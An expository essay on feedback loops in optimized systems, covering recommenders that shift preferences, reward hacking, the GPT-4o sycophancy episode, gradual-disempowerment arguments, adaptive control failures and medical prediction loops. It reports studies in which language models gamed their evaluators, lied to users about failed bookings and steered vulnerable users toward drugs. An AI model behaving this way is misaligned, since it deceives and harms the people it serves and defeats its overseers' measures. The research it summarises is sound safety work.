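Most of the simulated recommenders described so far changed people's interests by accident. They showed users what already interested them, and that interest grew. Jiang and colleagues' Optimal Oracle, which picked items because their appeal would grow, was an exception.

A change in people is a side effect if the system would have made the same choices even if the change did not affect its score. The objective rewards the change if causing it can raise the system's score.

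Suppose a site shows a viewer one video today and one tomorrow. The viewer has a 60% chance of clicking on a cooking video on either day. They have a 50% chance of clicking on an episode of a conspiracy series today, but if they see it, they have a 90% chance of clicking on the next episode tomorrow.

| Shown on both days | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
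| Cooking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Conspiracy series | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

A site that maximises today's clicks shows the cooking video, but any site that gives tomorrow's click more than a third of the weight of today's shows the series, including one that maximises total clicks. If the cooking video raised tomorrow's interest in cooking to 65%, the site maximising today's clicks would change the viewer too, but only as a side effect.

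Rewarding accurate predictions creates a different incentive from rewarding clicks. If a viewer has a 60% chance of clicking, the best guess is right 60% of the time. If the chance is either 90% or 10%, the best guess is right 90% of the time. A system scored on accuracy therefore gains as much from a viewer who has almost stopped clicking as from one who nearly always clicks.

### How tuning can restore a hidden incentive

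Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their scores by causing drift in their own data. They call the incentive to do this "hidden" when it exists but doesn't affect what the learner does. Training that rewards only the present score should keep the incentive hidden, because changing people can only improve later scores.

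They tested this with an agent that plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past. Its reward depends on whether it cooperates or defects now and on what it did in the previous round:

| Previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A learner that counts only the present reward should defect, and with ordinary short-sighted training it almost always did.

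Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes how fast they learn. Each learner still optimized only its present reward. But learners that had been cooperating had higher rewards when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them and cooperation spread. Cooperation spread most when populations were large and comparisons were frequent.

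Short-sighted training can also fail without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a learner that estimated the average reward for each action kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually cooperated after cooperating and often defected after defecting, so the two actions looked about equally good.

In another test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other in the next round. If both have a variance of 1, predicting zero gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just above 0.5 every round adds about 0.25 to one error but removes 1 from the other, for a total of about 1.25. Population-based training often led the learner to make this distorted prediction, which is less accurate in the current round but makes the next round easier to predict.

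Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender scored only on how well it predicted clicks. Showing an article raised interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations visited less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Because they built the drift into the simulation, the results show that population-based training can increase drift, but not by how much on a real site.

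They proposed rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner leaves a copy before it can benefit from the changes it caused there. This mostly worked in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

A company that repeatedly selects the version of its recommender with the best monthly engagement is running an outer optimization loop. This could restore the incentive to change users if each version serves the same users all month, because any engagement gained by changing them then counts toward that version's score.

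### Penalizing changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change people. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, infer how preferences changed, and use the model to simulate users' reactions to a new recommender.

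Each chosen item then gets three scores, based on the tastes the user has at the time, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. An ordinary recommender maximises only the first score. The penalised version maximises the sum of all three, so it scores lower when it leads people to items they would not otherwise have valued.

In their test, simulated users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, which gave the recommender an incentive to move users towards those tastes. The scores below come from systems trained directly on the simulated users, and the sums may be slightly off because of rounding.

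| Recommender | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but with items that users would have found almost worthless at the start. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, though less far. The penalty reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, a loss that few companies would accept voluntarily, although Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight.

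The penalty also worked when the system trained on the learned model of users instead of the users themselves. The sum of scores was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly, but it badly underestimated the harm, putting the unpenalized system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

Neither baseline is neutral. People's starting tastes reflect earlier recommendations, advertising and friends, and keeping those tastes fixed would discourage learning. Random recommendations also influence people, in ways that depend on what creators happen to have made. If half of all uploads promoted gambling, the "natural" change in tastes might be towards gambling.

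Carroll and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Ideally, they would compare users with people who could see and digest all the content, but nobody can do that, so they use random recommendations as an approximation. They treat a large departure from the baselines as a reason to investigate, which is sensible given that the baselines are imperfect.

Krueger and colleagues' approach doesn't require a baseline. They often prefer removing the incentive to change people over adding an incentive to keep them the same, because removing it leaves people free to change their minds in response to good arguments. But removing the incentive doesn't address side effects, and their experiments show how easily the incentive can return.

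### Language models that satisfy the judge

A system can also raise its score by exploiting a judge's weaknesses without changing the judge. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not improve.

A feedback loop can form during use, with no retraining. For example, a model that sees how many replies its last post received may make the next one angrier. Pan and colleagues (2024) studied the harmful side effects of such loops. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model repeatedly revised an essay while another scored it and suggested improvements. The model's scores diverged from those of human readers who had the same instructions.

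*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure during training. A model learned to solve reasoning problems using a language model's judgements as its reward. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Supplying the true answers to 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. The model couldn't influence these answers, so they acted like the stable signal in Hardt's analysis.

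Many of the questions people ask a chatbot, such as whether to leave a partner, can't be checked against a known answer, so developers often rely on approval instead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging some of these users to abuse drugs and telling others that failed bookings had succeeded.

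When only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to identify them from background details and behaved well with almost everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often detected no change. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead.

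Only one of the four scenarios clearly rewarded the model for changing what people did. In that scenario, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. This has the same structure as the two-day video choice, but Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic. In the other scenarios, the model mainly exploited weaknesses that users already had.

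### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in a real product. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

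Testing before release missed the problem partly because it also relied on users' approval. A small group of users tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and followed the users' response. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

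This is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a deployed model worse, although OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. Its account gives no evidence that the model had learned to change users to get better ratings later.

### What newer research has found

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to earn a high reward. Let $p$ be the original probability that the model agrees with a user's mistaken claim. In the simplest case of their analysis, every agreeing answer earns $\Delta$ more reward than every correction, and $\beta$ measures how strongly training optimizes the reward. The new probability $p'$ satisfies

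$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\beta\Delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $p = 20\%$ and $\beta\Delta = 0.5$, agreement rises to 29%. If corrections are instead rewarded more by the same amount, agreement falls to 13%. If the model never agrees with the mistake before training, agreement stays at zero.

If a developer retrained each new model with the same reward, agreement would rise from 20% to 29%, then to 40%, 53%, 65% and 75%. The log-odds of agreement would grow by 0.5 every round, as in the recurrence with $b = 1$, which has no stable point.

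Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions that included a user's mistaken belief. On roughly 30% to 40% of these questions, answers that agreed with the user earned a higher average reward than answers that didn't. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. In theory, subtracting a suitable penalty for agreement from the reward would prevent the increase, but this requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

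However, models often acquire most of their sycophancy before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on three sycophancy benchmarks. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training increased the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This fits Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which preference training can increase or decrease sycophancy.

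The answer also depends on the kind of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of open models. Before any assistant training, the models already deferred to claims in a question and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. At that stage they seldom abandoned their own answer because a user objected, but they did so more often after the training.

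In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people only modestly favoured more agreeable answers, often when agreement was appropriate. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage in votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but a 2.3-point disadvantage in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

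None of these three studies followed a product as it was retrained on its users' ratings, so they don't contradict OpenAI's account. Sycophancy could also pass from one model to the next without ratings, because OpenAI trains models to imitate answers written by people or by existing models, and an existing model's answers could be sycophantic.

For an objective to reward changing people, the change must also increase their later approval or use. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports evidence of this. Sycophantic answers could worsen people's judgement, yet people preferred and trusted the models that gave such answers and were more willing to use those models again. A developer that rewarded return visits would therefore risk rewarding dependence.

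Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, the most common of the severe problems they looked for. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average. But one of Anthropic's standard reward models, used to choose among up to 32 answers, neither strongly favoured nor discouraged such behaviour, and rewarding raw approval would probably have been worse than using this model.

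### Could institutions drift away from what people want?

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend these concerns to society as a whole. Together, their arguments have five premises:

1. Companies and governments will hand more and more important work to AI systems.
2. Developers will train these systems on measurable goals that differ from what people want. Clarke, in *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, gives the example "maximise positive feedback from your operator" in a summary of Christiano's argument.
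3. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces these, the pressure to serve people will weaken.
4. Problems will spread between institutions. For instance, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing policy.
5. People will eventually lose the power to correct the drift, and the loss will be permanent.

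The experiments in this section mainly support the claim about measurable goals. Scores rose while accuracy or honesty fell, and the GPT-4o update shows that this can happen in a widely used product. One reply is that institutions have always relied on imperfect measures, such as exam results and quarterly profits, and an imperfect measure can be better than none. A small number of true answers also prevented the collapse in reasoning accuracy. The premise is therefore most worrying where such checks are unavailable or organisations don't use them.

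No experiment described here tests whether AI will make institutions less dependent on people. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses serve people largely because people earn wages and spend them. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people could move into other work, but AI may compete with people in almost every kind of thinking.

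Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose influence over economic decisions even if income from investments or government payments kept them rich. People might keep that influence if AI systems faithfully followed their owners' wishes. But they argue that firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose out to competitors, so aligning each system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough.

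The GPT-4o episode gives some reason to think people would correct the drift, since OpenAI reversed the update within days. But this depends on people noticing the harm. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users gave below-average ratings to conversations where they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, but above-average ratings to those where they had adopted false beliefs.

Problems could also spread more slowly than Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. AI development needs investment, electricity and working supply chains, so serious social disruption might interrupt it. Courts, elections and rival companies can also counteract the problems. Harm passing from the economy to politics and back grows only if the loop gain is above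 1, and no study described here estimates that gain.

Kulveit and colleagues argue for permanence on the grounds that even brutal regimes have needed people to work for them, which limited how long they could neglect basic human needs. AI would remove that limit only if it could do nearly all the work that institutions need from people, including maintaining and defending the institutions themselves. The experiments on recommenders and chatbots can't show whether that will happen.

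## Models used outside the conditions they were fitted to

A system can fail even when its objective is right and its model fits the data well. The data show how the world behaved under the old decision rule, but optimization uses the model to choose a new one, and the model may be badly wrong about what happens under the new rule. A model's domain of validity therefore has to cover decision rules as well as outside conditions.

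*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews several designs for adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves while they run. The designs had flaws that weren't immediately apparent and usually showed up as unexpected instability. Anderson thinks engineers had good reason to distrust the technology. One explanation in the survey is that a fitted model of a process is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so switching to a controller that the model predicts will perform better can itself cause instability.

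### One motor, three models

Suppose an engineer controls the speed $y$ of a motor by sending it a signal $u$. The simplest useful model is $1/(s+1)$, where $s$ stands for "the rate of change of". Writing $y = u/(s+1)$ means that $(s+1)y = u$, or

$$\frac{dy}{dt} + y = u$$

If the signal jumps from 0 to 1, the speed rises smoothly towards 1 and reaches 0.63 after one second. The model $1/((s+1)(0.1s+1))$ adds another lag, a tenth as long, which might represent a delay in the motor's electronics.

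The controller compares the speed with a target $r$ and sends the signal $u = K(r-y)$. Here $K$ is the controller gain, or how strongly the controller responds to an error. (It is only one of the factors that make up the loop gain.)

With $K = 1$ and a target of 1, the two models' predicted speeds never differ by more than 0.063, and after one second both are 0.43. An engineer with slightly noisy records would reasonably keep the simpler model. In that model, the speed settles at $K/(1+K)$ with a time constant of $1/(1+K)$ seconds and never overshoots. A higher gain therefore appears to bring the speed closer to the target in less time, with no drawback, and an engineer who trusts the model will choose the highest gain available.

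At a gain of 100, however, the extra lag makes the speed overshoot by 58%. Now suppose the real motor has a third lag of 0.01 seconds:

| Controller gain | One lag | Two lags | Three lags (the real motor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | settles smoothly | settles smoothly | settles smoothly |
| 10 | settles smoothly | overshoots by 14% | overshoots by 18% |
| 100 | settles smoothly | overshoots by 58% | overshoots by 88% |
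| 130 | settles smoothly | overshoots by 62% | oscillates more and more widely |

The real motor has a stability limit. With three lags, deviations from the settled speed follow

$$(s+1)(0.1s+1)(0.01s+1) + K = 0$$

At the stability limit, the speed oscillates with constant amplitude, so $s = i\omega$. Substituting this gives $\omega^2 = 1110$ and $K = 0.111\,\omega^2 - 1$, which is about 122. Above that gain, the oscillation grows. The one-lag and two-lag models have no such limit, so every positive gain looks safe in them.

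The motor never changed. The shorter lags were present at a gain of 1 but hardly affected the speed, so the records from that gain showed almost no sign that strong feedback would make them decisive.

A model that is badly wrong about a system on its own can still be accurate about that system under feedback control. For example, the model $1/s$ wrongly predicts that a constant signal will make a motor with one lag speed up forever. But under a controller gain of 100, it predicts that the speed will settle at 1.00 with a time constant of 0.0100 seconds, and the correct figures are 0.99 and 0.0099. Gevers (2000) explains in *A Decade of Progress in Iterative Process Control Design* that a very wrong model can produce a very good controller if it is accurate about the features that matter for control. However, those features depend on the controller being designed, and the engineer has data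 only from the previous one.

### Adapting as fast as the process responds

The MIT rule, an early method of adaptive control, adjusts a controller's settings in the direction that would reduce the squared error. Its derivation treats the settings as fixed while the process responds to them. This is a good approximation only if the settings change much more slowly than the process responds.

Suppose a motor has the lags of 1 and 0.1 seconds, and that the controller sends it the signal $\theta r$. The correct value of $\theta$ is 1, but the controller has to learn this. For a constant target, the MIT rule is

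$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\gamma\,r\,(y-r)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adaptation. Combining this with the motor's lags gives $s(s+1)(0.1s+1) + \gamma r^2 = 0$, and $\theta$ settles only if $\gamma r^2$ is below 11. At the limit, the oscillation repeats every two seconds, which is about as long as the motor takes to respond to a change.

The limit depends on the square of the target. With $\gamma = 5$, the controller learns correctly at a target of 1, where $\gamma r^2 = 5$, but the oscillation grows at a target of 2, where $\gamma r^2 = 20$. An engineer who tested the controller only at low speeds would find nothing wrong, which helps explain why Anderson calls the rule's failure "unpredictable".

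A smaller $\gamma$ avoids this instability but slows learning. The same trade-off appears in the delay bound for controllers that correct old errors.

### Calm periods that end in bursts

Some adaptive controllers work well for a long time, suddenly oscillate, and then recover without help. Engineers call this bursting. It happens because a controller that works well produces little information about the process.

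Suppose an error $e$ follows $e_{t+1} = a e_t + b u_t$, where $u_t$ is the controller's correction. The true values of $a$ and $b$ are both 1, but the controller has only estimates, $\hat a$ and $\hat b$. It applies the correction $u_t = -(\hat a/\hat b)e_t$, which would remove the error in one step if the estimates were right.

While the process is calm, $e$ and $u$ are both close to zero, so every pair of values for $a$ and $b$ fits the data. Measurement noise can then move the estimates a long way without any visible effect. Suppose they drift to 0.6 and 0.2 before a disturbance creates an error of 1. The controller corrects three times the error. After each step, it makes the smallest change to its estimates that fits the latest observation:

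| Error | Estimate of $a$ | Estimate of $b$ | Share of the error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 300% |
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 50% |
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 133% |
| 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 89% |
| 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 104% |

The large errors provide the information that was missing during the calm period. The estimates still aren't correct at the end, but their ratio is close to 1, so the controller works. The process becomes calm, and the noise can start to move the estimates again.

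### Rohrs's counterexample

By 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew how many lags the process had, or a close equivalent. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed what could happen when this assumption failed.

In their example, the designer believes that the process is $2/(s+1)$ and wants it to behave like $3/(s+3)$. The controller sends the signal $u = k_r r - k y$ and adjusts both $k_r$ and $k$. If the designer is right, the ideal values are $k_r = 1.5$ and $k = 1$, and any larger $k$ is also stable. But the real process has some additional fast dynamics:

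$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

With these, the system becomes unstable when $k$ exceeds about 17. This is the same problem as with the motor, except that here the controller raises the gain itself.

The adaptation rule changes $k$ in proportion to the output times the output error. A small persistent disturbance, such as electrical hum, appears in both. If it is a sine wave with amplitude $a$ in each, their product averages $a^2/2$ instead of zero, so $k$ keeps rising. In one simulation, the output seemed to have settled while $k$ was still drifting towards instability. When the target was constant, Rohrs and colleagues found this drift at every disturbance frequency they tried.

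The drift can be very slow. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output. A constant disturbance of 3 took on the order of 1,000 seconds to destabilise the simulated system. By this rule, a disturbance of 0.003 would take about 30 years.

In a reply printed with the paper, the control engineer Karl Johan Åström argued that the real problem was a lack of information. With a constant target, the output is right whenever $k_r = k + 0.5$. The pairs (1.5, 1), (10.5, 10) and (18.5, 18) all satisfy this, so they fit the data equally well, and a disturbance can push the controller from one to the next. The last pair is unstable on the real process.

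The remedy is persistent excitation, which means that the input keeps varying in enough independent ways to determine every setting the controller adjusts. A constant target can determine one setting, and a sine wave two. Åström suggested adding small perturbations or switching off adaptation when the input doesn't vary enough, in line with the rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation could help but warned that the variation has to be at low frequencies, where the designer's model is accurate. When they varied the target at 16.1 radians per second, the variation itself destabilised the system within 20 seconds. A slightly larger variation at 8 radians per second did no harm.

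The two positions are compatible, and the argument brought the two sides closer. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) had concluded that the existing methods weren't serious practical alternatives to other kinds of control. In the 1985 version, they accepted these methods where engineers had a safeguard, such as a backup controller known to be stable. That same year, Rohrs, Stein and Åström (1985) worked on the problem together in *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control*.

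### The X-15 crash of 1967

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew at up to six times the speed of sound and above 350,000 feet. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at that height, so they needed a much higher controller gain than at lower altitudes. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, to adjust the gain.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that raised its gain until the system was on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The controller didn't need an accurate model of the aircraft's aerodynamics, and it generally performed well across 65 flights. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system for flight outside the atmosphere and for re-entry.

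But the size of the oscillation was a good guide to the gain only under some conditions. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could all look like oscillation, which made the controller lower its gain when it shouldn't have. Large commands could saturate the electronics and hide a real oscillation, and the gain then rose too far. The control surfaces would swing back and forth at their maximum speed in what engineers call a limit cycle, an oscillation that could continue indefinitely.

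Both errors appear in accounts of the flight of 15 November 1967. Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that an electrical disturbance began about a minute after launch, probably in an experiment on board. The disturbance repeatedly pushed the gain below the proper level and slowed the gain's recovery. The aircraft drifted off its heading and, after peaking at 266,000 feet, went into a spin at Mach 5.

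According to a NASA account of the accident, the aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at Mach 4.7. The pilot, Michael Adams, still had a good chance of recovering. Then the controller went into a limit cycle, which prevented it from reducing the pitch gain as the air got thicker. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so saturation in one could leave no control over the other. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams was killed.

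The controller's part in the final seconds is therefore fairly clear, but its part in the spin is less so. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the flight assuming that the electrical disturbance made the control surface on one side 80% less effective. The simulation reproduced the drift in heading, the spin and the limit cycle, but not the recovery from the spin or the excessive rocking of the wings before the drift.

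Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern adaptive controller that survived the same simulated fault. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, but one simulation of an assumed fault can't support that. The 80% loss is their own reconstruction, whereas Thompson and Welsh describe the disturbance as acting mainly on the gain.

### Remedies and their price

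The simplest remedy is to change the controller in small steps and compare each result with the model's prediction. Suppose the engineer with the three-lag motor starts at a gain of 1 and doubles it each time. The one-lag model predicts no overshoot, but the real motor overshoots by 3% at a gain of 4 and by 14% at a gain of 8. The engineer can stop there, well below the limit of 122, and refit the model.

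Each step also widens the controller's bandwidth, the range of frequencies at which it can respond. Faster control activates faster parts of the process, so the new data contain the information needed for the next step. However, reaching a good controller may take many rounds.

Factories already use a form of retraining. Gevers describes engineers who fit a model to data from the current controller, design a new controller from the model, and repeat. The fitting error depends on the new settings both through the model and through the data that the resulting controller would produce, but each round treats the data as fixed. Gevers reports that the procedure generally doesn't converge to the best achievable controller, for much the same reason that a stable model needn't be the optimal one.

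Most of the improvement came in the first few rounds, and the procedure typically diverged only when engineers continued beyond them. Stopping early can therefore be sensible, even without a proof that the process will converge.

Engineers can instead skip the model and measure how performance changes with the controller's settings. In each round of iterative feedback tuning, they run an extra experiment on the working process to estimate this relationship, then adjust the settings in the direction that improves performance. At the chemical company Solvay, six rounds cut the temperature-control error in a distillation column by 70%. The method is guaranteed to converge only if the controller is stable in every round.

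Persistent excitation has the same drawback as other forms of exploration, since a controller that keeps varying its inputs to learn also keeps disturbing the process.

Other remedies stop the settings from drifting by limiting them or pulling them back towards safe values. According to Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, these methods gain robustness by giving up exact tracking of the target. In one of Nguyen's examples, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilised the standard adaptive controller. A modified version tolerated delays of up to about 0.28 seconds, but it settled at 1.5 when the target was 1. Similarly, the penalty in regularized retraining can stop a runaway but leaves the predictions too low.

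A controller also needs a way to report that its goal is unattainable. Suppose the engineer wants the three-lag motor to settle within 0.5% of its target. The remaining error is $1/(1+K)$, so the gain $K$ must be at least 199, but the motor is unstable above 122. A controller that keeps raising its gain until it meets the goal will destabilise the motor. The engineer has to relax the goal or use a different kind of controller.

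### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

Economists met the same problem when governments used statistical models to choose policies. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, argued that these models describe how people behave under existing policies. If people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, a new policy will change their behaviour, and with it the relationships the model was fitted to.

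Suppose that unemployment, in percent, is

$$5 - 0.5\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose inflation varies between 1% and 3% for years, and people expect 2%. An economist who leaves out expectations will find that each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point, a relationship that fits the data perfectly. The model predicts that 6% inflation will reduce unemployment from 5% to 3%. That may work briefly, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% and the country is left with higher inflation.

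The motor's lags stayed the same at every gain, so a model with all three would have been right throughout, but in Lucas's case people respond to the policy itself. Lucas's critique implies that economists should model how people form expectations and make decisions, because those may stay the same when the policy changes. That is much harder than adding a lag, and the more detailed model can also be wrong.

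A related idea is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when authorities rely on it for control. Of the several ways this can happen, one doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call it the "extremal" form. Optimization pushes the system into a region where the measure and the goal no longer move together, although they did in all the earlier data.

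For example, suppose an app sends $n$ notifications a day, visits rise in proportion to $n$, and users' satisfaction is $n - 0.1n^2$. The company has tried one, two and three notifications a day, which gave satisfaction scores of 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1. The correlation between visits and satisfaction is above 0.99, so visits look like an excellent measure of satisfaction. But satisfaction peaks at five notifications and falls to zero at ten. If the company keeps maximising visits, it will go past both points, and the only sign of this in its original data is a slight curve.

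### How far the comparison with machine learning holds

The closest match is with systems that learn to control physical machines. Svedlund and Lennartson (2025) tested reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, on a simple model of an electric motor, then added a resonance or an extra lag that the learning method didn't account for. Both the learning and the stability of the resulting controller were "surprisingly sensitive" to these additions. Filtering out fast variations in the signals greatly reduced the problem.

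Rohrs and colleagues reported that such filtering didn't solve the problem for the adaptive controllers they studied, so a remedy for one learning method may not work for another. But reinforcement learning has the same basic weakness as classical adaptive control.

The comparison is looser for recommenders and lenders. The MIT rule fails because the controller adapts while the process is still responding. A lender that waits a year for repayments before refitting its model largely avoids this problem, but an advertising system that retrains every half hour still has it if users take days or weeks to respond fully to what they are shown.

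Persistent excitation is also harder to achieve in a large model. A sine wave provides enough variation for two settings, but a neural network can have millions of parameters, and no company can vary its decisions in millions of independent ways. Farina and Perdomo's 2026 method for retraining with fewer deployments has the same problem. A large model can still predict well without persistent excitation, because many combinations of parameters give the same predictions on familiar data. Those combinations may give very different predictions once the decision rule changes, much as Rohrs's controller could match a constant target with either a safe or an unstable pair of settings.

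Borrowers, viewers and patients may respond to the rule itself, as Lucas argued, whereas a motor responds to a given input in the same way whichever controller is running. Small steps therefore give a weaker guarantee in social systems than in machines. A small change to a credit score may have little effect for months, until applicants work out how to exploit it. But operators can usually restore a recommender's previous version within hours, while the X-15's pilot had only seconds to respond.

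## Medical predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Hospitals predict heart attacks, infections and deaths so they can prevent them. When they succeed, their records contain many high-risk patients who stayed well, and a model fitted to those records will underestimate the risk that the same warning signs indicate. *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) argues that the better a model and its treatments work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response.

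### A treatment that stops because it works

Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of a dangerous complication, a treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The hospital refits its risk model every year to the previous year's records.

| Year | Predicted risk | Treatment | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | no | 40% |
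| 3 | 40% | yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | no | 40% |

Each model accurately describes the year before, but if there are 1,000 such patients a year, the hospital fails to prevent 200 complications every second year. No prediction can come true, because any prediction above 30% leads to a risk of 20% and any other prediction leads to a risk of 40%.

This happens when a patient's risk is above the threshold without treatment but not with it, which in this example means an untreated risk between 30% and 60%. Patients at this moderately high risk lose out. The sickest patients keep getting treatment because their recorded risk stays above the threshold even after treatment, as when an untreated risk of 70% falls to 35%.

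Fitting the model to all past years doesn't help. The predictions are then 40%, 30%, 33%, 30%, 32% and so on. Since 30% isn't above the threshold, treatment still stops every second year.

The cycle doesn't require a sharp cutoff either. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, studied doctors who intervene more strongly as the predicted risk rises. The loop is then balancing, and exactly one prediction is self-consistent. They proved that if the loop gain at that prediction is −1 or stronger, retraining ends up alternating between two values unless it starts at exactly the right one. In one of their examples, a patient with predicted risk $\rho$ has an actual risk of

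$$\frac{1}{1+(1+\rho)^8}$$

The untreated risk is 50%. Successive models predict 50%, 4%, 43%, 6% and 39%, and their predictions eventually alternate between about 33% and 9%. The self-consistent prediction is about 19%, where the gain is −1.05.

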